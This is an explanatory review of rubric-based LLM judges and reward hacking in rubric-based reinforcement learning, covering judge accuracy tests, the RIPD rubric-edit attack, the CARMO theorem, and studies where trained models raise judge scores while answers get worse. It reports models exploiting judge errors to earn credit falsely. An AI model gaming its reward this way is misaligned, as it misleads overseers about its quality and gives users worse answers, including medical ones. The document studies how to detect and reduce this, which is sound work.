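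A perfect judge could also produce this result, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. "Mentions that the patient should rest" is more likely to be met than "gives the correct dose for a child with kidney disease". Suppose half the criteria are easy and 90% of answers meet them, while only 10% meet the hard ones. A classifier that can tell the two kinds apart would have a balanced accuracy of 0.9 even if the judge never made a mistake.

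Negative criteria could add to the effect. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked unmet, as we would expect if many of those criteria describe faults that most answers avoid. To find bias, researchers would need to test whether the text predicts the judge's errors, as measured against human verdicts.

Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the result, so they ran two further experiments. In the first, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote pairs of answers, one that met a criterion and one that violated it. The judge was right about both answers in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing independently on each answer. It judged about 60% of individual answers correctly.

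The second experiment kept the answer the same and used Mistral to reverse the meaning of the criterion. The judge changed its verdict as expected for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. The researchers' standard, that a good judge should always change its verdict, is too strict. For example, an answer that never mentions vaccination meets neither "recommends the vaccine" nor "advises against the vaccine", and in most cases the judge did mark both versions unmet.

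The first experiment is better evidence that this judge was poor. But Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, and the best judges in RuVerBench had balanced accuracies above 0.90 on much longer texts.

The rubric survey by Chen and colleagues describes an attack called RIPD, which makes small, natural-looking edits to a judge's rubric. These edits lowered the judge's accuracy in a chosen subject by up to 27.9% while its benchmark results held steady. A model trained on that judge's preferences can keep the bias even after someone corrects the rubric.

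According to the survey, the order of the rubric in a prompt can also bias a judge, and switching to another judge doesn't remove this bias. Grading each criterion in a separate call avoids any effect of the order of criteria.

### Why training on a score is different

Many developers now use rubric scores as rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum:

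judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

In an ordinary evaluation, random errors mostly cancel out, and a bias shared by all systems doesn't affect their ranking. In training, however, a model can raise its score by increasing either true quality or the bias term. Reward hacking occurs when the bias term grows while true quality stays level or falls. For example, if the judge gives a little extra credit for a tidy bulleted summary, the model may learn to start every answer with one.

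A high correlation between automatic scores and human judgments before training doesn't guarantee much afterwards, because it was measured on the model's earlier answers, and training changes what the model writes.

### The CARMO theorem

One theoretical result seems to rule out fixed rubrics altogether. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, some true quality function is uncorrelated with every weighted score based on them. The proof goes as follows:

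1. Treat each criterion as a function cᵢ that assigns a number to every combination of question and answer. A rubric score is then S = α₁c₁ + … + αₙcₙ + β.
2. Subtract each criterion's average, which doesn't affect any correlation.
3. Treat the resulting functions as vectors. Two of them are at right angles if their product averages zero, which means that they are uncorrelated.
4. The n criteria span a space of at most n dimensions. If there are enough different answers, the space of all possible quality functions has more dimensions, so it contains a function R at right angles to every criterion.
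5. Whatever the weights, S is uncorrelated with R. Its mean squared error can't be lower than the variance of R, which is the error from always guessing the average.

A small example with two criteria shows what such a function can look like:

| | Cites sources | Covers side effects | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | Yes | Yes | High |
| Report 2 | Yes | No | Low |
| Report 3 | No | Yes | Low |
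| Report 4 | No | No | High |

Half the reports that cite sources are good, and so are half of those that don't. The same is true of mentioning side effects, so no weighted sum of the two criteria correlates with quality. But this can only happen if a report that does neither is as good as one that does both.

The theorem shows only that such a function exists, and the function may not resemble anyone's idea of a good report. A realistic quality function will probably correlate with sensible criteria. For example, LLM judges using DEER's 101 general items had an average correlation of 0.64 with experts.

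The theorem also gives no reason to prefer criteria written separately for each question, the method Gupta and colleagues propose, though there may be other good reasons to do so. If a program writes up to n criteria for every question, an answer's mark on each criterion is still a fixed function of the question and the answer, so the same proof applies. It even applies to a human expert's scores.

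Gupta and colleagues present the theorem as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as proof that such criteria perform badly in complex real-world settings. The rubric survey goes too far in concluding from it that a fixed rubric's chance of matching true quality approaches zero as tasks become more varied.

### Scores that rise while answers get worse

Training studies provide much stronger evidence of a problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

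Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three stronger judges reject / weight of all new credits

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so most of the apparent progress was false by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

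HealthBench scores followed a similar pattern. The model trained with the weaker judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

In 36% of the false credits, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, the same error that Peng and colleagues found in RuVerBench. In 35%, it credited something the answer hadn't stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. These shares barely changed during training, so the model seems to have triggered more of the errors that the judge was already prone to.

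Using a better judge doesn't make up for qualities missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with the stronger training judge, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A preference for length is unlikely to explain why judges without the rubric preferred the original model, since the trained model's answers were longer.

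*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger effect in medical consultations. Training raised coverage by five points but lowered appropriateness by 28, to less than half its starting value. The decline appeared only on criteria that the researchers had kept out of training. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in nearly all of them.

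The independent graders in these comparisons were language models, so the results don't directly show how people would judge the answers. The three stronger judges used by Mahmoud and colleagues had a macro-F1 of about 0.80 against human graders, similar to the agreement between people on such tasks. The trained models were also small and their answers shorter than research reports, but long reports have more room for padding, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear.

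### When all the best answers get full marks

Rubric scores also separate answers less well as the answers improve. Chen and colleagues point out that a list of met and unmet criteria distinguishes poor answers from acceptable ones but does little to separate good from excellent. They cite a study of the Tournament-GRPO method, which found that rubric scores for the best answers bunched together and soon reached the maximum.

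A common training method, GRPO, can make this worse. It compares each answer's reward R with those of the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 16 excellent answers all meet all 20 criteria, but the judge wrongly marks one criterion unmet in one answer. That answer scores 0.95 instead of 1, and its advantage is −3.9. It would get the same advantage if it had met none of the criteria, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. When scores are near the maximum, training can therefore turn the judge's small mistakes into a strong signal.

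*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Late in training, the model earned 98.0% of the available reward on medical questions and 94.8% on science questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it average scores of 28.2% and 50.4% on separate test questions. Because the test questions and rubrics were different, the size of the gap means little by itself, but Claude's scores had been higher earlier in training.

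### Changing the criteria during training

If a model learns to exploit a fixed rubric, one remedy is to keep changing it. The rubric survey describes two methods that do this:

- OnlineRubrics compares answers from the current model with answers from a reference model and writes new criteria based on the differences.
- DR Tulu, a project that trains deep research systems, adds positive criteria for newly found knowledge and negative ones for tricks that appear during training. It also removes criteria that no longer distinguish the answers.

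Both should help with the ceiling and with gaps in the rubric, but the survey bases this on how they work and reports no measured reduction in reward hacking. New criteria can catch only the faults that their writer notices, and the same weak judge can still give credit for requirements that an answer only partly meets.

Yang and colleagues tested a method that takes fewer resources. At each training step, they ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, the same ones for all answers to a question, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't raise the score every time. The table shows the scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the test questions.

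| | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Best score during training, all criteria | 31.2 | 67.5 |
| Late average, all criteria | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| Late average, about 30% ignored | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| Late average, about 50% ignored | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Ignoring criteria reduced the drop in score but didn't prevent it. On science questions, the score fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points for ordinary training. Stopping ordinary training at its best score would have helped more, because that score was about ten points above the late average of either alternative.

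### Held-out judges

To know when to stop training, developers need a measure that isn't used in the training itself. In the medical run, the training judge's score on the test questions kept rising to 72%, while the score from Claude peaked around step 240 and then fell. A judge that is always too harsh or too lenient would shift its whole curve but couldn't make the two scores move in opposite directions, so this split is a useful warning even if neither judge's scores are accurate. Claude costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so using it every 20 steps is affordable, but grading every training answer with it would be expensive.

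Mahmoud and colleagues offer a check that needs no second judge. The model writes answers given the rubric, and they measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. During training, this measure correlated with the stronger judges' scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when those scores did. But the stronger judges used the same rubric, so the check probably can't detect faults the rubric doesn't cover.

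A held-out judge that uses the training rubric has the same limitation, so comparisons without a rubric are especially informative. The held-out judge should also come from a different model family than the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge related to the training judge detected the decline but underestimated it. After training, it passed answers on nearly half of the physicians' criteria where DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them, up from about a quarter before training.
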